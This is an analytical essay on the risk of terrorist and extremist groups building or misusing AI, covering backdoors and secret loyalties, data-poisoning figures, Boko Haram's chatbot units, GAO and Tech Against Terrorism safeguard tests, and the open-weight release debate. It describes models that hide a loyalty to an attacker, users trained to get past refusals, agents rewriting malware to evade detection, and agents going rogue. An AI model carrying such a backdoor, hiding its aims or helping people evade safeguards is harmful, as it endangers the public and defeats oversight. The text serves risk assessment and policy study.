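- A **backdoor** makes a model behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then do something harmful. An army's drone might refuse to fire at anyone displaying a certain marker. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the trigger never comes up.
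- A **secret loyalty** needs no trigger. The model looks for opportunities to advance the attacker's interests in whatever situation it finds itself, and hides that it is doing so.

Backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, planted text in public code collections that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards, but this falls far short of giving the model a purpose of its own.

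Banerjee and Aarne also use an experiment by Anthropic researchers to show how good a company's filters would have to be. The researchers planted a backdoor with just 250 malicious documents. The number needed stayed about the same for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger ones were trained on far more text. The 250 documents contain about 287,000 fragments of text. If a filter caught 99.9% of such material, an attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million fragments, which is still only about 0.0003% of a training set of 100 trillion fragments.

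The calculation is alarming, but it extrapolates to a model with five trillion weights, hundreds of times larger than the largest model in the experiment. It also leaves out some of the attacker's difficulties. The attacker would have to hide a thousand times as much material, and someone outside the company can't see whether any of it has survived. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack "spray and pray", and they doubt that it could create anything as precise as a secret loyalty.

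They consider nation-states the most likely attackers. They rate terrorist organisations moderately likely to try but less likely than states to succeed, because small budgets and limited skills would restrict them to crude attacks on public data, which companies can detect more easily. They base this rating on general reasoning about motives and resources and give no percentage or list of terrorist attempts, so "moderately likely" is an informed guess.

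Judging by the motives Banerjee and Aarne describe, the result would usually be a partial system. They expect terrorists to want support for their cause, control of territory or protection from the US military. A drone that spared a group's fighters would suit those aims, but it would be no use to a group that wanted everyone dead. They also expect fear of retaliation or prison to discourage some attackers. Such fear would have less effect on people who believed the world was about to end.

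Insiders are the weak point in the reassuring half of Banerjee and Aarne's assessment. Employees can reach the data that companies use in the later stages of training, examine the filters and prepare material that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne also rate attacks by insiders as moderately likely, and they count people with ideological motives among those insiders. A cult member who worked for an AI company would belong to both of their categories, with a terrorist's aims and an employee's access. This isn't far-fetched, since Aum attracted qualified scientists, but a convert would need the right job and would have to deceive colleagues for a long time.

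Secret loyalties matter more for the future. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models they knew lacked the intelligence, situational awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but that models might soon have them. The attacker might not need a new method, because the same corrupted data that gives a weak model a crude bias could give a stronger one a goal that it pursues with some cunning. The danger therefore grows with every improvement the company makes to its models.

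Besides using filters, companies can keep tamper-proof records of their training data, examine the weights for signs of a backdoor, and limit what a model may do even after it has passed its tests. Banerjee and Aarne consider all of these defences underdeveloped. Still, a group that instructs or retrains its own model faces none of them, which gives most groups a strong reason to choose that easier route.

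### Training a model from nothing

A group that trained its own model wouldn't depend on a supplier or have to remove any refusals, but developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Take the model that Banerjee and Aarne use in their filter calculation, with five trillion weights and 100 trillion fragments of training text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment:

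6 × (5 × 10¹²) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10²⁷ operations

If one specialised chip usefully performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the job takes 3 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 95,000 chips running for a year. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, it costs about $2.5 billion. If each chip draws a kilowatt, they need 95 megawatts in total, enough for a large town. These are round numbers, and designs that use only some of their weights for each fragment are much cheaper. Even so, no plausible adjustment brings the job within reach of an ordinary terrorist group.

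Aum Shinrikyo was unusual in having about $1 billion, enough on paper to pay for a system costing a few hundred million. But training a leading model also takes a large team that has done similar work before. Aum's scientists were mostly inexperienced, and people with the right experience can get well-paid jobs elsewhere.

A smaller model would cost far less to train. The calculation assumes 20 fragments of text per weight, so a model with a tenth of the weights also needs a tenth of the text. Training it therefore takes a hundredth of the computing, which reduces the cost from $2.5 billion to $25 million. A rich cult could afford that, but the result would probably be no better than the models the cult could download for free.

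This method would be much harder to keep secret than any other. Aum ran its weapons factories for years, but a project on the larger scale would need tens of thousands of chips from a few suppliers and a power connection large enough to run them. If the group rented the computers instead, the rental company might well ask what such a large order was for.

After all this, the group would still have to fine-tune the model towards a harmful goal to make it hostile, as it would with a downloaded one. The group couldn't avoid this step by training only on writings it approved of, because there are too few of them to train a capable model. If the 134 million posts behind GPT-4chan averaged 50 fragments each, they would total 6.7 billion fragments, about one fifteen-thousandth of the 100 trillion.

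A group might eventually need fewer staff, because it could hand much of the engineering to AI agents. Newsroom America noted a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But agents can't supply 95,000 chips, and in METR's tests they were weakest at the kind of judgement needed to decide what to try next.

Theft would get around most of these obstacles. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI system could leak by accident or that malicious people could steal it. A group that obtained a leading model's weights would not have to make the enormous investment needed to develop it. The group would only need to retrain the model and find enough computing power to run it.

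## What terrorist and extremist groups have done with AI so far

Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, is the best-documented terrorist user of AI, and it used the same chatbots as everyone else rather than taking any of these routes. Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, described how the group used them in *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published the study on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

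### Boko Haram's AI units

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in summer 2025 and early 2026 (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). The interviewees came from both major factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, known as JAS.

According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before attacks, they asked for help identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons and improving explosives. During attacks they asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. One fighter recalled that the group once sent 200 men into a battle and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. ADF Magazine, a US military magazine about African security, reprinted another former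 member's remark to Juelich that the chatbot was "like a human robot".

Both factions set up specialist AI units behind the front line. The units put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria who had links to Islamic State. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions up and waited for answers. Juelich told AFP that the factions had "institutionalised" AI (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). This arrangement can survive the death of any one member who knows how to use the tools.

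Foreign jihadists visited ISWAP's camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders to use AI, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops and taught the commanders how to phrase requests and get past refusals. JAS received training from other jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks this knowledge spreads through the same routes that already carried weapons skills and drone techniques between armed groups. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on smaller wars, independently lists the transfer of skills out of conflict zones as one way such wars might increase catastrophic terrorism.

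The chatbots refused some requests, but former members said the refusals were manageable because trained users could usually find a way around them or ask the foreign trainers for help. The study did not check whether these methods would still work against the newest safeguards.

### How much the testimony can support

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The evidence that AI helped is former members' beliefs about cause and effect. A man who saw a bigger explosion after his unit consulted a chatbot would naturally credit the chatbot, but the improvement could have come from the foreign trainers who visited the camps in the same years. Likewise, the fighters might have learned from losing 60 men that smaller units were better.

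Some former fighters may exaggerate to hold a researcher's interest, and others may play down their own part for fear of prosecution. Some accounts are probably second-hand, since so few members could use the tools. Accounts from 27 people can show that something happened, but not how common it was across two factions.

Other features of the study make outright invention unlikely. Juelich said that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and that getting people to talk took a lot of trust, according to *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a piece circulated by MCAC, a Maryland centre that shares security information. Repeated interviews let a researcher compare a person's story with earlier versions. Members of rival factions, with different trainers, described the same kind of unit. Much of the detail, such as who paid for subscriptions and who needed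 whose permission, is too mundane to be boasting.

It seems reasonable to believe that the units existed, but how much they helped is much less certain. AI companies could settle part of that question if they found the units' accounts, because their records might show what the units asked and what answers they received.

### Testing what the models will give away

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tried to measure how often AI models refuse harmful requests, which interviews can't show. Its paper *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* describes the result as the first benchmark, or standard test, built specifically for terrorist misuse of AI.

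The organisation's fuller account, *Guardrails Under Test*, describes a pilot in which testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The testers had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot covered 26 categories from the list. They asked each question once, in writing, and did not follow up. Each question had three versions, with a harmful purpose, an innocent purpose or no stated purpose.

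The graders looked for "uplift", meaning help beyond what a person could put together from ordinary public sources. To judge this, the testers had an agent run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would have found in a similar time, and compared it with what the AI had provided.

| What the pilot measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Responses that gave usable help with a weapon or a mass-casualty attack | About a third |
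| Outright refusals | 57% |
| Responses that gave a warning, then the content anyway | 15% |
| Refusals when the request concerned explosives | About 80% |
| Compliance when it concerned avoiding detection, planning by agents or autonomous operations | About two-thirds |
| Compliance by two models without their safety training | 89% and 100% |

When only the stated purpose of a request changed, compliance ranged from 17% to 42%. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the searches had found. Nine gave instructions that the graders considered accurate enough to act on.

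*Guardrails Under Test* calls every figure a lower bound because real users can rephrase a question and ask again. That is true of how easily a persistent person could get an answer, but not necessarily of the danger. Even when an answer is more useful than a web search, a benchmark can't establish whether the person reading it could carry it out.

The overall share of about a third is also an average across models ranging from small open ones to the leading closed ones. The two models without safety training raise it somewhat. If every model contributed the same number of responses and all the answers from those two counted as usable help, they would account for about 7 percentage points (2/27 × 94.5%). Leaving them out would reduce the overall share from about 33% to 28%, so they don't explain most of the result. The small sample is a bigger problem, because 2,500 responses spread over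 27 models and 26 categories leaves three or four per model in each category, too few to rank the models on any particular subject.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested fewer systems in more depth. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. The investigators randomly assigned each platform either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, and ran the experiment once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

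All four platforms produced a plan in under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards responded, sometimes by suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with widely known techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts, including the commander of a bomb squad. The GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but it thought the platforms helped by combining it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

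All four attempts succeeded, but the sample is tiny. If each attempt had only a 47% chance of success, all four would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The tests therefore show that safeguards fail more than rarely, but not that they fail almost every time. Neither the GAO's summary nor ABC News describes a comparison team that worked without AI, so the saving of weeks or months looks like an estimate. The investigators may also be better at planning and checking than most would-be attackers. The companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

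In March, a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had asked the GAO how AI has changed what violent extremists can do. The covert tests don't answer that question, because they measured what a determined person could get from four products. The Tech Against Terrorism pilot measured what 27 models provide on the first request.

### Real plots and attacks

Tech Against Terrorism also counts actual cases. By its 2026 tally, AI had served as an operational assistant in more than 30 plots or attacks, which involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The tally can't show how much difference AI made, because an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed just as many people without it. It also probably understates how often attackers use AI. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that prosecutions reflect what people were doing months or years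 earlier and leave out anyone who was never charged.

Many attackers who use AI don't belong to an organised group. ABC News mentions gunmen who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. *Guardrails Under Test* treats people who radicalise themselves online as a greater concern than organisations, and argues that a chatbot which withholds technical instructions can still encourage someone, correct their mistakes and make them feel taken seriously. A 117-page study by the Middle East Media Research Institute claims that organised jihadists increasingly use AI for propaganda, recruitment and operations. According to Swindle (2025), in *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals*, the institute also argues that nobody can predict the biggest threats, a claim that may be true but that no evidence could disprove.

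AI companies see some attempts that never reach a court. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that people in China, Russia and Yemen used Claude to write software for weapons or to support weapons programmes. ABC News adds that the users in Yemen tried to build missiles and failed. Such failures are useful evidence but rarely become public, because neither the plotters nor the police have much reason to announce them. Anthropic's own report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), presents the company's most notable and novel cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so it doesn't show how common such attempts are or how often they fail.

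### Better versions of old methods

Most of this record consists of familiar kinds of violence in which the attackers used AI for advice. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and popular platforms instead of building advanced systems themselves. Propaganda and recruitment are likely to be among the most important uses. HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats* summarises the brief's main point as being that AI lowers barriers by making existing activities faster, cheaper and easier to take up.

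In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke write about how Islamic State innovates and object to a habit among analysts of treating violent extremists of every kind as "swift and skilled adopters" of new technology.

Juelich's findings fit the CSIS view better than the headlines about them suggest. The former fighters she interviewed described stronger bombs, better-planned raids and more useful reviews afterwards, all of which insurgents wanted long before AI. But CSIS treats propaganda as a leading area of change, while the fighters described AI being used in every stage of an operation.

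Her findings are harder to reconcile with Broekaert and Clarke's scepticism, at least about the speed of adoption. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the former members say foreign trainers were teaching ISWAP commanders to use AI in 2023. Some of those trainers had links to Islamic State, the group Broekaert and Clarke discuss. It is less clear whether ISWAP was also skilled. It needed outside teachers and gave only a few people access to the tools, which suggests that its leaders found AI valuable but hard to use. Evidence from one insurgency, even a well-documented one, also can't show how quickly extremists in general adopt technology.

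Cumulative changes can still be large. A force of 200 that learns to raid in groups of 20 could mount ten raids instead of one. The CSIS brief gives the September 11 attacks, which killed almost 3,000 people with ordinary airliners, as an example of terrorists adapting existing technology. Gradual change can also alter how terrorist groups are organised. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* describes how digital technology from the 1990s onwards allowed loose networks to replace closely knit organisations.

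Some former Boko Haram members told Juelich that they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI had remained conventional. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* gives two reasons why advice alone might not take them much further. First, a lack of knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to building a weapon, since a group also needs materials and organisation, as Aum Shinrikyo discovered. Second, groups that depend on local people for recruits and supplies risk losing both if they kill indiscriminately, though that risk would do little to restrain a group that wanted to kill everyone.

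### Has any group built a hostile system of its own?

There seems to be no public record of a terrorist or extremist group building a capable hostile AI system. Boko Haram's units asked questions of assistants that companies had trained to be helpful, and the harmful purpose came from the fighters. Researchers and a prankster made the best-known extremist models, and Hall knew of no chatbot built for terrorist radicalisation.

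The closest cases come from spies and criminals. Anthropic describes an espionage group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that built a system of AI agents around Claude. The agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Humans chose the targets and stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. In one theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, AI agents did nearly all the work.

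Both groups gave a lasting harmful goal to a model someone else had built, which is the easiest way to make a hostile system. They still depended on Anthropic, which disrupted both operations. The spies appear to have had state backing, so they don't count as a malicious group, and the thieves wanted money rather than casualties. But the method requires neither state backing nor a profit motive, and Anthropic expects more users, from lone individuals to organised groups, to adopt it. The Tech Against Terrorism results make this more worrying, because the models were far more willing to help with autonomous operations than with explosives.

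The lack of a known terrorist case is more reassuring if such a project would be likely to become public. Suppose five groups had secretly built hostile systems. If each project had a 50% chance of becoming public, all five would stay hidden only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If each had a 5% chance, they would all stay hidden about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence that no group has trained a large model from scratch, which would be very hard to hide, but poor evidence that no group has retrained a downloaded model on its own computers and not yet used it.

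The Boko Haram case shows that analysts can miss a group's use of AI for years. Former members said the training sessions began in 2023, but the study that revealed them came out in July 2026. In between, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication". That was a fair reading of the public evidence at the time, but it was probably wrong about ISWAP.

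A hostile AI system that had injured many people would be harder to hide than one still in preparation, because there would be victims. But a hospital whose records had been wiped might not know whether a person or an AI agent had done it. The public record is therefore better evidence that no such system has caused a disaster than that nobody has tried to make one.

The lack of a known case also doesn't show that these groups couldn't build a hostile AI, because most of them have had little reason to try. An insurgency wants advice that its commanders can accept or ignore, and a paid AI subscription appears to have supplied it. If companies became much better at refusing terrorists, a group that lost its subscriptions would have more reason to run and alter its own model.

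## How access to AI models and tools changes the risk

A group that loses its AI subscription can download a model instead, and downloadable models keep getting better. Wider access raises the risk because more groups can build a hostile system and each has a better chance of success.

### Counting groups and chances

Suppose N groups each try to build a system that does serious harm, and each has the same chance p of succeeding in a given year. One group fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N groups fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

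1 − (1 − p)^N

| Groups (N) | Each group's chance per year (p) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 33% |

These figures only illustrate how the formula behaves, since nobody has a good estimate of N or p. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, so halving each group's chance lowers the risk about as much as halving the number of groups. For example, 100 groups at 0.1% also give about 9.5%. The risk also grows over time. If 200 groups kept trying for ten years at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one success would be about 86%.

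The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, worried about "millions of independent fingers on the button" of a doomsday machine. One person's irrational act, or even one error, could kill everybody. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the machine, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. No such button exists yet. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a small group could end humanity only with enormous leverage from technology, so the long-term risk depends a good deal on how widely technology and know-how spread. They were especially concerned about "deskilling" in biotechnology, where new techniques reduce the training and experience a job requires.

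The table probably overstates how much risk newcomers add, because groups that can take part only now that the tools are easier to use are likely to be less competent than those that could already do so. Suppose 20 capable groups have a 0.1% chance of success each and 180 newcomers have a 0.01% chance each. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.999²⁰ × 0.9999¹⁸⁰, or about 3.7%, compared with 18% if all 200 groups had a 0.1% chance. Even many incompetent groups add only a modest risk unless the tools also make them more competent.

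The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because 200 groups that download the same model share its strengths and weaknesses. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a given year that the model enables an attack that defenders are unprepared for, in which case each group has a 10% chance of success, and otherwise every group fails. Each group's overall chance is still 0.1%, and the expected number of successes is still 0.2 a year. But the chance of at least one success falls from 18% to about 1%, and if the model does enable the attack, about 20 groups succeed in the same year. Shared tools can therefore make both quiet years and years with many disasters more likely, so a long quiet period would be weak evidence of safety.

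### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Wider access matters more because some open-weight models, which people can download, are only months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

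Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in overall ability, and cybersecurity matters more for an agent that attacks computer networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by a research group, put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with its May estimate of four months for overall ability. The best open-weight model in the cybersecurity comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that two slightly older open models matched closed models released four to seven months before them on the institute's own cyber tests. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

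Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model would perform in a plot, since the details of the plot won't be in any benchmark.

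The effect of a lag of a few months depends on how fast the best models improve. If the length of task that an agent can finish doubles every four months, a rough estimate based on METR's figures, an open model six months behind the best can manage tasks about a third as long (2^1.5 is about 2.8). When the best agents can finish a 40-hour task half the time, a group using that open model could expect the same success rate on a task of about 14 hours. This is a real handicap against a defender with a newer model, but not against a hospital that hasn't updated its computers.

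A malicious group needs only a model good enough for its plan, even if others have better ones. Once a closed model is that good, the group may have to wait only a few months for an open one. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models' performance within a year, so a group that waits longer may not need to rent computers.

### Why a release is permanent

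A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its closed model can retrain the model, close accounts or switch the service off. None of these measures affects copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. *Guardrails Under Test* describes the safeguards of every open-weight model as probably removable, and for that reason calls release "potentially catastrophically irreversible."

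Removing safeguards is already common. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper counted about 7,000 models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and warned that current defences fail after very little retraining. Other models have few safeguards to begin with. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both medical and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

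A developer who wrongly withholds a harmless model can publish it later, but publishing a dangerous model can't be undone, and only one developer has to do it. If each of ten developers independently had a 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous model as safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Developers influence one another, perhaps for the worse. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a company that released a model after judging it safe under its own rules, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Once one such model is available, the next developer can reasonably argue that releasing another adds little risk.

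### The Belfer Center pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. Casper and colleagues, including Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, did this for terrorism in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026). The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, at any stage from a model's training onwards, might contribute to a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It includes two imagined scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

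In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, a Harvard Gazette interview by Pazzanese (2026), Casper thought a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. He expected the harm to come through biology, chemistry or computer networks, which are also the areas that companies and government institutes mainly test. In the interview, an attack counts as a major event if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds.

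That prediction is less bold than it sounds, since it excludes only well-guarded closed models and models that are neither open nor advanced. It could also be hard to disprove, because almost everyone would call a closed model's safeguards poor after it was used in an attack. The prediction can be tested only if someone defines "poor" beforehand. The GAO's investigators got attack plans from all four leading chatbots they tested, which suggests that many models may have poor safeguards.

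But the prediction is useful for assigning responsibility. Companies decide how well to guard a closed model and whether to publish an open one months or years before any terrorist is involved. The paper's emphasis on these choices is a reasonable correction to accounts that hold only the terrorists responsible for an attack. The companies' choices don't necessarily matter more than the group's own skill, though. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and years without interference, and still failed at biological weapons.

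An event can also be major by Casper's definition without involving a hostile system. If a group used a chatbot to plan a bombing with 60 victims, the bombing would meet the threshold even though the chatbot had no harmful goal. The pre-mortem is therefore more relevant to how groups get access to AI than to whether they would build a machine that pursues their aims.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open-weight models can argue from marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose each of 200 groups has a 0.1% chance of success using textbooks, search engines and older models, and a 0.12% chance with a new model. The new model raises the chance that at least one group succeeds from about 18% to about 21%. Banning it would remove the added three percentage points but leave the original 18% chance.

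The history of terrorism gives this argument some support. According to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, many of the AI threats that analysts expected remain hypothetical, and terrorists have generally preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. But open-weight models increasingly fit that description. Dynamite, which the same article places among the origins of modern terrorism, was invented in 1867 and had become an ordinary weapon a few decades later.

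Judging each release by its marginal risk can also hide a large total increase. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 10% over its predecessor, no single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The right comparison therefore depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to publish one more model should compare it with what is already available, but a government setting policy for the next decade should consider the whole series.

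Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded from experience that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had been open. Anthropic had previewed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026 and warned that the fallout could be severe if such abilities spread. Lambert judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 later reached the same level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public sign of harm. "Black October", a flood of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive software overhaul he expected.

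A month is too short to settle the question. If a model had a 50% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and the risk were spread evenly, it would get through its first month without one about 94% of the time (0.5^(1/12)). The risk in the early months should be even lower, because attackers need time to learn what a new model can do. Lambert's evidence counts against predictions of immediate collapse, and he was right to hold people to those predictions. But it is weak evidence about what a patient group might do with the same model file in two years.

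Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For roughly $1,000 each, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Lambert also rightly observed that finding the flaw was only one stage of an attack, and that a criminal would still have to get people to visit a booby-trapped website. A counterargument is that agents are improving at the other stages too, but his point explains why a frightening test result may not be followed by a disaster.

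#### Defenders with the same tools

The Firefox experiment can also support the case for openness, since researchers found the problem and published a warning. Transformer argues that open-weight models give startups, teachers and governments tools they couldn't otherwise get, and let independent researchers study the systems directly. A small country's power company may be unwilling to send details of its network to a foreign AI firm. With an open model, it can look for weaknesses in the network without sharing those details with anyone.

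Whether equal access favours defenders depends on what they are defending. In software, defenders can search for flaws before attackers do, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Over time, that could make software safer than it was before AI, although the transition may be difficult. Biological threats are harder to defend against because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing software. Someone could therefore consistently support open models that are strong at hacking and oppose open models that are strong at designing pathogens.

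#### Power in a few hands

Keeping weights closed is also dangerous, because if only a handful of companies and governments can run the most capable models, everyone else depends on their good behaviour. Customers can't inspect a closed model for a secret loyalty to its owners, and if the owners abuse their position, customers have no comparable model to use instead. A government or company with a monopoly might manage to take over a country with AI, which terrorists are unlikely to do. A supporter of openness could accept that open models will cause some additional attacks and still think that preventing such a takeover matters more.

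This seems to be the best argument for openness, but publishing weights spreads power less than one might think. An owner of 100,000 chips can run far more copies of the same model than an owner of ten. Open models also take months to match the leading companies' newest closed ones. Other ways to limit these companies' power include competition among them, public oversight, and inspection of closed models by outside researchers. Supporters of openness can fairly ask for proof that these measures work.

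People worried about AI escaping human control have another reason not to oppose every release. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the costs and benefits of publishing models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Its author worries most about an AI takeover and wrote partly to discourage poorly targeted advocacy. On this view, extra deaths from terrorism have to be weighed against the effect of openness on the risk of takeover. Outside researchers might learn how to control powerful systems by studying open models, or a reckless developer might use the same models to move faster. Either effect could outweigh the harm from terrorism, so confident conclusions about the balance deserve caution.

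Companies on both sides of the debate over open-weight models have commercial interests in it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who warned that if open-weight models came to dominate, the result could be "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models. Moonshot had practical reasons to favour open weights. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had used up its computing capacity. By publishing the weights, it could let other organisations run the model on their own machines and still gain ground on its American rivals. Neither company's interest makes its argument wrong, but Moonshot's case suggests that firms will keep publishing weights for business reasons, whatever safety researchers advise.

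### Would anybody stop it?

The argument's fourth premise is that nobody would stop a hostile system in time. Developers could refuse to publish the model a group needs, a supplier or neighbour could report the group, and defenders could contain the system once it acted. The premise is true only if all of them fail.

Events in 2026 make failure easier to imagine, at least on computer networks. Pazzanese reports that agents belonging to four AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) went rogue that year and broke into hundreds of systems run by businesses and governments in the United States and Australia. Unlike those developers, a terrorist group would have no reason to prevent such breaches, and it could keep its agent running after the first one was detected. But no disaster large enough to meet Casper's definition followed, which suggests that breaking into many systems is not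 enough to cause mass harm.

#### Layers of protection and what survives release

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists several they have tried on models used in biology. They leave dangerous data out of training, or train the model to "unlearn" it afterwards. They restrict who may use the model, screen users' requests and the model's outputs, and try to lock the weights so that further training can't easily restore a skill they removed.

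Suppose each of these five measures fails against a determined group 30% of the time, and the failures are independent. All five then fail together about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If the developer publishes the weights, the group can run the model itself, so restrictions on users and screening no longer apply. The other three fail together 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If further training also reliably undoes the unlearning and the lock, only the filtering of training data remains, and the group gets through 30% of the time. The 30% figure is invented, but the order in which the protections disappear is realistic.

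Filtering training data is the most durable measure because fine-tuning works best at bringing out what a model has already learned. A group that wanted to restore missing knowledge would have to find suitable material and train the model on it, which requires some of the expertise the group hoped to get from the model. But an agent may be able to look up on the web what its training left out. A developer also cannot filter out the skills behind a cyberattack without ruining the model's ability to program, because breaking software and repairing it draw on much the same knowledge.

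Developers would also have to agree on what to filter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds no clear, consistently applied boundary around the abilities that create the greatest biological risks. It cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most are presumably harmless, but one careless developer could release abilities that the others had filtered out.

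#### Checks on buyers of computing power

Companies that sell or rent AI chips could verify who their customers are and ask what large orders are for. These checks would work well against a group that wanted to train a leading model from scratch, since it would need tens of thousands of chips, but they would do almost nothing against a group that retrained a downloaded model. An order for eight chips looks like the orders of many students and small businesses, and a group that already owns suitable hardware doesn't need to place an order.

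The checks might regain some value if a group tried to use its system on a large scale. One agent may run on modest equipment, but thousands working at once need a great deal of computing power, and a company that rents it out could notice a new customer with no obvious business. A group could get around this to some extent with stolen accounts and hijacked computers. But a group that has to hide its computing will probably run fewer agents than it would like, which lowers p even if it doesn't stop the group.

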